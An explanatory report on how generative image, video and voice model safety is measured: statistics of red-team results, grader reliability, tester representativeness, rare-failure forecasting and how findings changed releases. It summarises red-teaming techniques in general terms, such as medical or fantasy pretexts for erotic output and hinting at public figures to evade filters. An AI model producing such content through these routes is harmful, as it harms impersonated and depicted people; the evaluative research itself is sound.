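The card does not give the number of prompts, but all nine percentages in the sexual category fit a set of 193. If that inference is right, Images 2.0 failed on four prompts, Flare on two and Sunburst on one. (A multiple of 193 would fit too, but the numbers of failures would still be small.)

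To check whether such a difference could be due to chance, OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. Both products received the same prompts, so a prompt on which both succeeded or both failed does not help to show which is better. The test counts only the prompts on which exactly one of them failed. If the products are equally good, each of these prompts is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided version calculates how often coin tosses would give a result at least as uneven:

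p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of prompts on which exactly one product failed, k is the smaller of the two products' failure counts among those prompts, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The p-value from the inferred counts depends on whether Sunburst's one failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed. If it was, the models differ on three prompts, Sunburst did better on all three, and p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. If it was on a different prompt, the models differ on five, Sunburst did better on four of them, and p = 2 × (1 + 5)/32 = 0.375. Neither value is close to 0.05, which agrees with the card's statement that no difference in the share of unsafe images shown was significant.

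Even if Sunburst had not failed at all, the improvement would not have been statistically significant. The older product failed only four times on this test, so the score would have been four to none, which gives p = 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six to none. The extremism category is an even clearer case, because the fall from 2.56% to zero is consistent with a single image out of 39.

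These results are compatible with a large improvement in how well Images 2.5 blocks sexual images, or with none. On prompts about wrongdoing, the share of unsafe images shown rose from 2.45% to 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare. OpenAI calls these regressions minor and not statistically significant, but a small test also can't rule out that the newer models are somewhat worse.

OpenAI marked other differences as significant, in 12 of its 60 comparisons with Images 2.0. All 12 concerned how often the model made a safe picture or the safeguards blocked the request. For example, Sunburst made a safe picture for 87.7% of hateful prompts, compared with 82.7% for Images 2.0. OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so chance alone could have produced about three significant results, but most of the 12 are probably real. They are evidence that Images 2.5 responds to more bad requests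 with acceptable pictures, but not that fewer forbidden pictures get through.

### How well image graders agree with people

All of these scores depend on the automated grader. For Images 2.0, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements, which removes random mistakes, such as inconsistent labels for a borderline image, but not mistakes the grader makes every time. In standard mode, the grader labelled 2,427 images as acceptable. If 1% of those labels were wrong and the safeguards missed the same images, about 24 more violating images would have got through, nearly doubling the published 27.

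The grader and the safeguards could easily miss the same images if they are similar programs. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, a 2026 paper on making image models safer, used a nudity detector to steer the model away from nudity and warns that scoring the results with the same detector could bias them. The researchers added two other models as graders. One of these, GPT-4o, declined to score some unsafe images, and they counted all of those as unsafe. Leaving them out would have made the method look safer than it was.

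*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared three moderation programs with people's labels on 1,500 generated images, each labelled by at least four people. Agreement between people, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance), was 0.85 for sexual content but only 0.61 for hate speech. People's labels are therefore a fairly firm standard for judging sexual images, so the programs' errors on those images are harder to attribute to disagreement among people.

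| Program | Precision on sexual images | Recall on sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 98.2% | 30.4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 20.1% |

These errors affect a measured failure rate in a simple way:

measured rate = true rate × recall / precision

If OpenAI's tool were the grader, it would count only 31% as many sexual images as a model really made. Rekognition's count would be only 9% too high because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, but more than a third of the images it counted would be harmless.

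The researchers counted even mildly sexual images as violations, which made the test harder for the programs. OpenAI's tool was good at ranking violating images above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more violations. It is also a general moderation tool, not the grader from OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI has not published any comparison between that grader and people.

A developer can correct for a grader's errors by having people label a sample. *RISE* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming method, has people label about 1,300 images and multiplies the failure rate measured by the grader by the grader's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add back the violations that the grader missed. In its worst case, graphic violence from Google's Nano Banana 2, precision was 38% and recall was 75%, so for every 100 flagged images, about 38 would be real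 violations and the grader would have missed about 13 more. When the failure rate is below 10%, *RISE* has people check all the flagged images, since most could be false alarms. OpenAI's failure rates for Images 2.5 are mostly below 3%, so the same check would make sense there.

Vague rules cause some of the disagreement. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) tests a rule against showing people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way". The grader was right about 74% of the images. Its accuracy rose to 98% when the researchers replaced the phrase with an angle of more than 90 degrees, partly because the new question was easier to answer. But the new rule would prohibit an image of a diver doing the splits in mid-air and allow a suggestive pose at a smaller angle.

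Developers also define violations differently. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on Google's image classifier, relabelled part of a public test set according to Google's own policies and reports that the number of violations dropped significantly. On Google's internal test, the classifier had an F1 score of 88.6% for sexual images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' measurements of ShieldGemma imply an F1 score of about 13%. The two tests used different pictures and definitions, and possibly different versions of the classifier, but the gap shows that a developer's own score can be a poor predictor of results on other tests.

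Using several graders can expose doubtful cases. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combines three existing safety judges because they often disagree about the same request or response. *MUSE* (2026) tests a judge that sorts replies to multimodal prompts into five levels, from direct refusal to full compliance. The judge matched people's labels on 66.4% of 140 replies. It caught 94% of the replies that people considered compliant, but people agreed with only 58% of its compliant labels. People disagree too, and on one boundary between levels they agreed with each other slightly less (a kappa of 0.56) than the judge agreed with them (0.61).

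### Graders that listen

Graders of spoken replies do fairly well when only the words matter. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) compares three language models with three human annotators as judges of voice assistants' responses. For each assistant, the judges' scores were within 5.5 percentage points of one another. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), an automated judge matched human labels on 82% of 50 safety items.

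Tone of voice is harder to grade, and the choice of grading model matters a lot. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) compared scores for how well speech followed instructions about vocal style. Two people's scores had an average correlation of 0.596, where 1 is perfect. Gemini's scores correlated with people's about as well, at 0.640, but GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.355. A developer that used GPT-4o to detect harmless words spoken erotically might therefore miss much of what people would hear.

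*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested audio models on 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn. The audio gave the models evidence that a transcript leaves out, but combining it with the transcript did not always help and sometimes interfered. When the researchers replaced turns in safe dialogues with synthetic speech, the models rated them 0.014 to 0.031 points safer on a scale from 0 to 1. This small shift matters to developers that convert written tests to speech. People, by contrast, recognised 97.2% of a sample of unsafe dialogues but also marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe.

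General-purpose models are especially poor at judging whether a voice has changed. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with human listeners. The models agreed well with people when they had a stated answer to check, such as whether the voice had read out the right number. They agreed much less when judging whether a voice still sounded like the same speaker under stress, such as when furious. The researchers suggest that programs built to compare speakers may do better. To test for unauthorised voice generation, developers should therefore use such a program rather than a chat model, and have people check a sample of the results.

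### What a fixed test misses

Automated tests go out of date. OpenAI gave external testers successive snapshots of GPT-4o, and a prompt that worked on an early snapshot may exploit a weakness that no longer exists. If a later model passes that test, we learn only that the old weakness has not returned. The old prompts also can't test new features, such as the animated GIFs in Images 2.6. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from one point in time may not reflect the risks of an updated system.

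Developers can also tune a product to a test, even unintentionally. Ayllon and colleagues found signs of this in most of the 11 speech-recognition models they examined. When they silenced names and numbers in recordings from a public test, some models still transcribed the missing words, presumably because they had memorised the answers. A company's private safety test is less exposed, but its staff can still adjust filters until the product passes. OpenAI used red-teamers' findings to tune Sora 2's filters and to build its test, but does not say whether it reserved some prompts for the test. If it did not, the scores probably overstate how well Sora 2 handled new attacks.

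The developer also writes the rules that define a failure. If it decides to allow pictures of public figures, as OpenAI did in 2025, its failure rate can fall even if the pictures stay the same. OpenAI says it designed the prompts for Images 2.0 and 2.5 itself, and does not mention external testers' conversations as a source. It also wrote the rules and built the safeguards and the grader.

Findings that fit no category are the easiest to lose. *Just a strange pic* (2025) studied the reasons that people from diverse backgrounds gave for rating AI-generated images as safe or unsafe. Fixed categories missed many of these reasons and hid disagreements. Distorted bodies and mismatches between the prompt and the picture also affected people's judgements, but safety forms usually have no box for them.

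A score also counts all failures in a category equally. A mildly suggestive picture and a pornographic deepfake of a colleague each count as one failure, even if testers rated their severity very differently. Developers could keep that information by weighting failures by severity or publishing the severity ratings next to the score. They could also report how many findings never became tests. OpenAI has not published that number for any of the products described here.

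## What a small group of testers can show about millions of users

If a tester gets an image model to undress a volunteer in a photograph, that one picture proves that the failure exists, no matter who the tester is or how many attempts it took. But 1,000 attempts without a success would not prove that the failure is rare across all the requests users will make, because the tester's requests may not resemble theirs.

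To show that a failure is rare, a developer needs a sample that resembles real use, such as a random selection of users' requests. OpenAI had something close to this for DALL·E 3 when it analysed more than 100,000 requests from people trying an early version. Red-teamers' requests don't resemble real use, because the developer chooses the testers and asks them to look for failures.

### Why testers' results can be too high or too low

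A product usually fails more often for red-teamers than for users, because red-teamers are trying to make it fail. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 paid testers attacked text chatbots built by the American developer Anthropic. The testers reported succeeding about 35% of the time, but this figure does not estimate how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

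Suppose a product fails on 5% of adversarial requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and one request in 1,000 is adversarial. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or about 0.015%. Testers who send only adversarial requests would measure a rate of 5%, more than 300 times the overall rate.

Testers can also get unsafe output less often than users do. A tester who gives a voice model 100 short commands may never hear it drift into another voice, but a user who chats with it for an hour might. Users also speak languages that no tester knows, and they try again when they dislike a result. With OpenAI's 2025 image generator, prompts imitating ordinary use appeared to produce unsafe output more often than red-teamers' prompts did.

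How testers are paid can also affect the measured failure rate. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their testers for each set of five conversations, and some testers finished tasks quickly by reusing one template, changing only a word or two each time. Later versions of a template reveal little that the first did not, but they raise the failure rate if the template works and lower it if it doesn't.

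### How many attempts it takes to find a failure

Suppose a failure happens with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. The chance that n attempts reveal the failure at least once is:

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the testers have about a 63% chance of finding the failure. They would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance.

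The table shows the chances for 100 attempts and for 15,000, about the number of videos Sora's red-teamers tested. The last column applies each rate to the 4 billion images that users make each week with OpenAI's products.

| True failure rate | Chance that 100 attempts find it | Chance that 15,000 attempts find it | Failures in 4 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | 40 million |
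| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Almost 100% | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 78% | 400,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 14% | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 4,000 |

A campaign of 15,000 independent attempts would therefore probably miss a failure that users would meet 40,000 times a week. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give a similar example for text. A model that answers a million queries a day, and produces a harmful output once in a million, will produce an average of one a day. (It won't do so every day. By the formula above, the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, and some days will have several.)

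The formula also assumes that the testers make the kind of request that can cause the failure. If a voice model drifts only when the user speaks Thai, testers will not find the problem in a million English conversations.

### What it means to find nothing

If testers find no failures, the developer can use the same formula to work out how common the failure could still be. The usual method is to find the rate at which n attempts would have only a 5% chance of missing it every time, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, the answer is close to:

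95% upper bound = 3 / n

After zero failures in 100 random trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After zero failures in 15,000, it could be as high as 0.02%, or 800,000 failures in 4 billion images.

The rule also applies to safeguards. If OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice check on 100 deviations and the check caught them all, it could still miss up to 3% of similar ones.

The trials have to be a random sample of the kind of use the developer wants to measure. If 15,000 randomly chosen user requests produce no failures, the developer can claim a failure rate below 0.02% for those users. The same result from 15,000 red-team attempts is encouraging, but it shows only that these testers did not succeed and does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

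### Many attempts by a few people

Even if the testers were typical users, 15,000 attempts by 20 people would tell the developer less than 15,000 attempts by 15,000 people. Each tester has favourite subjects, a native language and a certain level of skill, so one person's attempts tend to have similar results. Statisticians call this clustering, and they correct for it by calculating how many independent attempts would be worth as much:

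effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per tester, and ρ measures how similar one tester's results are to each other. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different testers, and 1 if all of a tester's attempts have the same result.

In a hypothetical campaign, 20 testers make 750 attempts each and ρ is 0.05. The denominator is 1 + 749 × 0.05, or 38.45, so the 15,000 attempts count as about 390. If no attempt finds a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/390, or 0.8%. With no correlation it would be 0.02%, so even a correlation that looks negligible makes the bound about 40 times weaker.

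More attempts by the same testers would hardly help. With 20 testers and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number of attempts can never exceed 400. Spreading the same 15,000 attempts over 200 testers would raise it to about 3,200 and lower the bound to 0.09%. However, the developer can't measure ρ from a campaign that finds no failures, so they have to take the figure from earlier campaigns.

About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' 324 testers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, and some testers were much more effective than others. The researchers adjusted for both differences, and their main comparisons between models still held. This supports their findings about which models were harder to attack, but it does not make the testers representative of users.

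Participation in a public contest can be even more uneven. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) invited anyone to find innocent-looking prompts that produced harmful images. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, half tried seven or fewer, while one person tried 7,161 and supplied about 37% of all submissions. To keep this person from dominating the results, the researchers used only a random sample of 147 of the person's submissions and repeated the analysis with ten different samples.

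### Estimating how many problems nobody has found

A developer can also compare the problems found by two groups of testers and use the overlap to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one group finds 30 separate problems, another finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second group found a third of the problems the first group had found. If it also found a third of all the problems there are, its 20 problems are a third of the total, so the total is 60:

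estimated total = (found by first group × found by second group) / found by both = (30 × 20) / 10 = 60

The two groups together found 40 different problems, so about 20 remain.

The estimate is too low if the groups have similar habits. If both begin with the same well-known tricks, they might both find 15 of the same problems instead of 10, and the estimate would drop to 40. The groups would have found 35 different problems, so the developer would think only five remained. Problems that neither group could find do not affect the estimate. If another 60 problems occurred only in Portuguese and neither group spoke it, the estimate would still be 60. The estimate can also be too high if the developer gives the groups different subjects, because their findings will then overlap less than they would by chance.

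Testers often share blind spots. Ganguli and colleagues' paid testers never tried to get harmful computer code, even though the models had learned from some code. None of the 38,961 attempts asked the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that the company's own staff found. Two groups of similar paid testers might have missed both, and the overlap between their findings would not have revealed the omissions.

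For its 2025 image generator, OpenAI used testers from both its own network and Scale AI, so it could in principle compare two groups. To do so, it would have to stop them from sharing discoveries during the campaign and decide when two findings are the same problem. If one tester gets a nude picture with a medical pretext and another with a science-fiction one, counting them as one problem increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

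### Who does the testing

A small group can show that one product resists the same attacks better than another. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Van Doren and Ford had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts, half text only and half text with an image. They sent every prompt to four models and had 17 other people rate the replies for harm. About 62% of the replies from Pixtral 12B, made by the French company Mistral, were harmful, compared with 39% for Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, 19% for GPT-4o and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

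The models all received the same prompts, so gaps this large are good evidence that some resisted these attacks better than others, but they don't show that most of Pixtral's replies to ordinary users were harmful. The prompts dealt with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, and the models replied in text, so the percentages can't be applied to impersonation, sexual images or copyright.

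Even the ranking of models can depend on the testers' language. For *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had translators put the same prompts into Mexican Spanish, then tested newer models on both versions. The table shows how often each model gave a reply that annotators considered at least mildly harmful.

| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
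| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |

Pixtral Large did worst in English and Qwen Omni did worst in Spanish. Asking the model to play a role was less effective in Spanish than in English, while harmful images with innocent captions were more effective. Ford and colleagues attribute these differences to safety training that depends on the language of the request. They argue that more lenient Spanish-speaking annotators could not explain the differences, because leniency would have moved all the results in the same direction.

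That rules out a uniform difference between the two groups of annotators, but not every difference. Nine people judged the English replies and nine others judged the Spanish ones. If the Mexican annotators were stricter about replies to harmful images and more relaxed about role play, the results would look the same. Having bilingual annotators judge both sets would help separate the two explanations. In either case, a developer that tests only in English should not assume its failure rate applies elsewhere.

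Ford and colleagues collected 52,272 ratings from only 363 scenarios, and the choice of scenario affected the results more than the choice of model. More ratings of the same reply make the verdict on that reply more reliable, but they don't show how the model would respond to scenarios outside the set.

Testers' backgrounds may matter as much as their language. *STAR* (2024) describes a method for red-teaming language models that can measure this, in which members of a demographic group carry out half of the attacks aimed at that group and outsiders carry out the rest. A developer could similarly test voice models by giving half of the conversations in each language to native speakers and half to fluent non-native speakers. If the native speakers noticed many more changes of voice, the developer would know that non-native speakers were the wrong testers for this problem.

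Anyone could enter Adversarial Nibbler, but its participants were not representative of the world's population. Its organisers advertised mainly to academics and ran events at American universities. From website visits, they estimate that about 58% of participants were in North America and hardly any were in Africa. However, the contest captured something closer to accidental misuse than most red-teaming does, because participants reported using no particular attack method in half of their submissions.

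### Who judges the results

A failure rate also depends on the people who decide what counts as a failure. In Adversarial Nibbler, five raters with safety training checked each of the 1,518 submissions. The table compares their labels with the participants' labels. The raters could apply any label to any image, so the two columns do not always refer to the same images.

| Type of harm | Images with this label from the participant | Images with this label from at least three of five raters |
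|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The raters and participants largely agreed on how many images were sexually explicit, but the raters saw almost none of the bias that participants reported. Quaye and colleagues suggest that how people judge bias depends heavily on their own experience, and they acknowledge that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants. The contest's scoring may also have encouraged participants to look for sexual images, because they earned points for each rater who agreed that an image was unsafe.

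In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at who disagrees. They showed 1,000 images from the contest, 300 of them in the sexual category, to 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of these groups.

The average differences were small. A randomly chosen woman's rating had a 55% chance of being more severe than a randomly chosen man's, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black and White raters and 50.3% for the youngest and oldest groups. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the image, the figures fell to 52% for gender and 53% for Black and White raters.

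Small average differences between groups can still change whether a particular image is flagged. The researchers simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Women flagged between 9 and 14 images in each category that men would probably have passed. South Asian raters flagged several sexual and violent images that others would have passed. Age made little difference in these two categories. Ethnicity mattered most for images involving bias.

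People probably disagree less about a typical image than these results suggest, because the researchers chose images that had divided the contest's trained raters. Overall agreement was 0.24 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.85 for sexual content in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' set of generated images.

Agreement between raters also depends on what they are asked. In *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), a paper on suppressing risky content, three annotators rated the sexual explicitness of pictures on a five-point scale that defined each point. The reliability of their average score was 0.888, which implies about 0.73 for a single annotator. Agreement was easier because half of the prompts were harmless. But people can also agree that a picture shows partial nudity while disagreeing about whether it is harmful. A developer that wants consistent scores should ask raters about explicitness and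 decide separately how much its product should allow.

Raters with safety training also differed from the diverse group, missing relatively few of the sexual and violent images but many of those involving bias. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not tell whether the difference came from the training or from who the raters were.

Judging whether an attack succeeded sometimes takes specialist knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues' testers asked for instructions on making weapons and drugs, and the researchers were not sure the testers could tell whether the answers would work. Three reviewers rated the success of 1,000 sampled attacks, and agreement among them and the original testers was only 0.32. Ahmad and colleagues expect such judgements to need more knowledge as models improve.

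### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A model that refuses a request once may comply if the user repeats it. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open text models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A tester who tries each idea only once will therefore miss many failures.

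Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not happened yet. For each request in a test set, they measure the probability that the model will respond in the forbidden way, even if it never does so during the test. From the requests with the highest probabilities, they estimate how the maximum probability grows as the number of requests increases.

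Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In Jones and colleagues' model, each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by the same proportion. The exponent would be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests, a chance of one in 460, and about 1.8 for 100,000 requests, a chance of one in 60. The test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no failures, yet the model predicts that some user among 100,000 will find a request that causes a failure about once in 60 tries.

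The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their broader test of forecasting the riskiest request, 72% were that close. The average error in that test was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

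The method assumes that test requests and user requests are drawn from the same distribution, so it can correct for how few attempts red-teamers make but not for how unusual red-teamers are. Jones and colleagues suggest using past requests or a small public trial, but acknowledge that users change their behaviour and attackers adapt. Their forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many requests as their tests, and forecasting for a popular image product would require extrapolating much further.

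To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make it less safe. They collect harmful answers from the copy and reduce each answer's weight in proportion to how much less likely the original model is to produce it. For example, if the copy gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the request to the original model.

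OpenAI's test of Sora 2 did not use this kind of weighting, so it could not estimate how often the released model would produce a violation.

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues applied their methods to generated images or speech. In principle, a developer could generate several hundred pictures from each prompt and count the forbidden ones, as Jones and colleagues did with text in a smaller experiment. External testers could do this too, but the weighting method, which takes less computation, requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording can change a request's probability of failure by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one prompt is of little use in estimating the probability for other wordings of the same request.

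### The charge of "security theatre"

Some critics think red-teaming reassures the public more than it should. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied 104 research papers and six public accounts of red-teaming, including those for GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. They conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer.

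Feffer and colleagues' main complaint is that the term "red-teaming" can describe almost anything. The exercises they studied differed in who took part, what they looked for and how long they had. Paid members of the public often spent less than an hour on a task and concentrated on failures that were easy to produce, so more difficult risks may have gone untested. Only three of the six accounts included specific examples of harmful output, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. The researchers warn that developers could use red-teaming as a stamp of approval, announcing that it took place without reporting the results.

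They also point out that none of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that withholds a model has little reason to publish a report about it, so a study of public accounts would rarely include such cases. A company that fixes a problem may also have no need to cancel the release.

Feffer and colleagues still see some value in red-teaming. In all six cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want developers to use it alongside other methods, such as audits, and to publish more about what they did.

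OpenAI largely accepts this. Ahmad and colleagues cite the criticism, thank Feffer for advice and agree that red-teaming is "not a panacea". They list discovering new risks as the first of red-teaming's four purposes and give the example of GPT-4o imitating its users' voices. Showing that this could happen didn't require a random sample of ordinary requests, and a test designed in advance would have included it only if someone had already thought of it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper on Microsoft's experience, likewise presents red-teaming as a way to go beyond standard tests by imitating real attacks on complete products.

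Red-teamers looking for unknown problems should not behave like average users, which is a good answer to the complaint that they are unrepresentative. But if the purpose of a campaign is discovery, finding no problems is not evidence that the product is safe for millions of people.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models and that red-teaming is only a small part of what safety requires. For example, a campaign might establish that a voice model refuses to imitate a named politician without anyone asking whether banks should still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity.

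Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming campaign. Before testing starts, developers should be able to say what would count as success and how much risk they will accept. If OpenAI had published a limit on acceptable risk for sexual deepfakes before testing an image model, outsiders could have compared the results with it. Without a published limit, a developer can decide that whatever failure rate it gets is low enough.

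## How results change what is released

If testers find that a video model will generate footage of a real person saying things they never said, the developer has several options short of cancelling the launch.

| Response | Documented example |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model | OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to guess traits such as intelligence from a speaker's voice. |
| Tighten a threshold | OpenAI made Sora's checks stricter for uploads that included people, after testing how well they caught nudity. |
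| Withhold a feature | Google DeepMind restricted Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in an edited video. |
| Restrict who can use it | OpenAI offered the first Sora only to adults, and let only some of them upload pictures of people. |
| Release in stages | OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a limited number of invitations. |
| Delay | OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode twice before shelving it. |
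| Accept the remaining risk | OpenAI released Images 2.5 although a few adversarial sexual prompts still got forbidden pictures past its safeguards. |

Retraining changes the model itself, so it benefits every product that uses the model, but it is slow and rarely fixes a problem completely. Retraining GPT-4o to refuse questions about a speaker's intelligence and to hedge its answers about accents raised the share of such questions it handled correctly from 60% to 84%. Changing a filter's threshold is much quicker, but a stricter filter blocks more legitimate requests.

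Withholding a feature prevents its misuse more reliably than filtering does. At launch, Sora 2 could not turn one video into another, and OpenAI blocked all video uploads. This prevented fraudsters from using it to alter genuine news clips, but also filmmakers from using it on their own footage.

In a staged release, the developer can watch for misuse while few people have the product, although the first users may not behave like later ones. Google also expands products gradually around the world to allow time for safety work in different languages and regions, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

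Every release involves accepting some risk. OpenAI argued in Sora's system card that preventing every harmful use that depends on context would be neither practical nor advisable. Its example was a protest scene, which could belong in a film but could also mislead people if someone presented it as news.

### Voice Engine

The clearest documented case of a developer holding back a product because of impersonation risk is OpenAI's Voice Engine, a model that can clone a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 but at first used it only with voices the company had chosen. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) lists two such releases: ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023 and a text-to-speech service with six preset voices that November.

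In late 2023, OpenAI began letting a few partners clone voices. Doctors used a video from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. OpenAI had planned to open the tool to as many as 100 developers, but The Japan Times (2024) reports that the company reduced the number to about ten after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. The case shows that outside objections can shrink a release, but it is not evidence that red-teaming did so.

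OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) sets out the partners' conditions. They needed the original speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also thought any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

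OpenAI has since opened voice cloning to more businesses under the name Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but only for eligible customers. OpenAI's current developer guide describes a version of the consent check in which the speaker has to read out a set sentence giving permission, and the voice has to match the sample the customer wants to clone. The guide does not mention a no-go list, though OpenAI may use one without disclosing it.

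The consent sentences are public and never vary, so an impostor could try to produce one with another company's cloning tool, as researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with other products. Limiting access to approved customers offers some protection, since OpenAI knows whom to hold responsible.

A newer feature has no such limit and lets any API customer create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, without a recording or anyone's consent. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person. But testers of DALL·E 3 got pictures of public figures by hinting at who they meant. A careful description of a famous voice might work the same way, so testers should try it.

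### Whether testing caused the changes

In system cards, companies often write that red-teaming "informed" a safeguard. That could mean testers discovered a serious flaw and the company fixed it, or that they confirmed what its staff already planned to do. To tell which, we would need to see the finding, the decision and a new test of the same problem. The four cases below come closest to providing all three.

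| What testing found | What OpenAI changed | Published result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sometimes imitated its user's voice | Added a program that ends the conversation if the voice is wrong | The program caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's test | How often users heard a wrong voice before and after |
| DALL·E 3 drew public figures whom testers had only hinted at | Added refusals, a longer blocklist and an image check | For explicit requests, the share of images showing public figures fell from 2.5% to zero | An earlier figure for hints |
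| Medical and fantasy settings weakened Sora's safeguards against erotic video | Added safeguards that it did not specify | None for these settings | Any figures from before and after |
| GPT-4o identified people by their voices | Retrained the model | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% | Whether external testers found the problem |

The voice imitation case is the best documented. Ahmad and colleagues trace both the safeguard and the test for it to red-teaming data, so the evidence that red-teaming led to the safeguard goes beyond the order of events. But OpenAI has not reported that the original testers retested the model after the fix.

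The before-and-after measurements for DALL·E 3 cover requests that asked for public figures outright, but the testers had found that hinting at a public figure worked. OpenAI published only a later measurement for hints, so we can't tell how much the safeguards helped with those.

Comparing an early model with the released one also can't isolate the effect of a particular fix. GPT-4o's training changed in many ways between those versions, and any of the changes could have made it better at refusing to identify speakers. A fairer test would run the same snapshot with and without the fix. OpenAI did something similar when it improved DALL·E 3's check for sexual images one step at a time.

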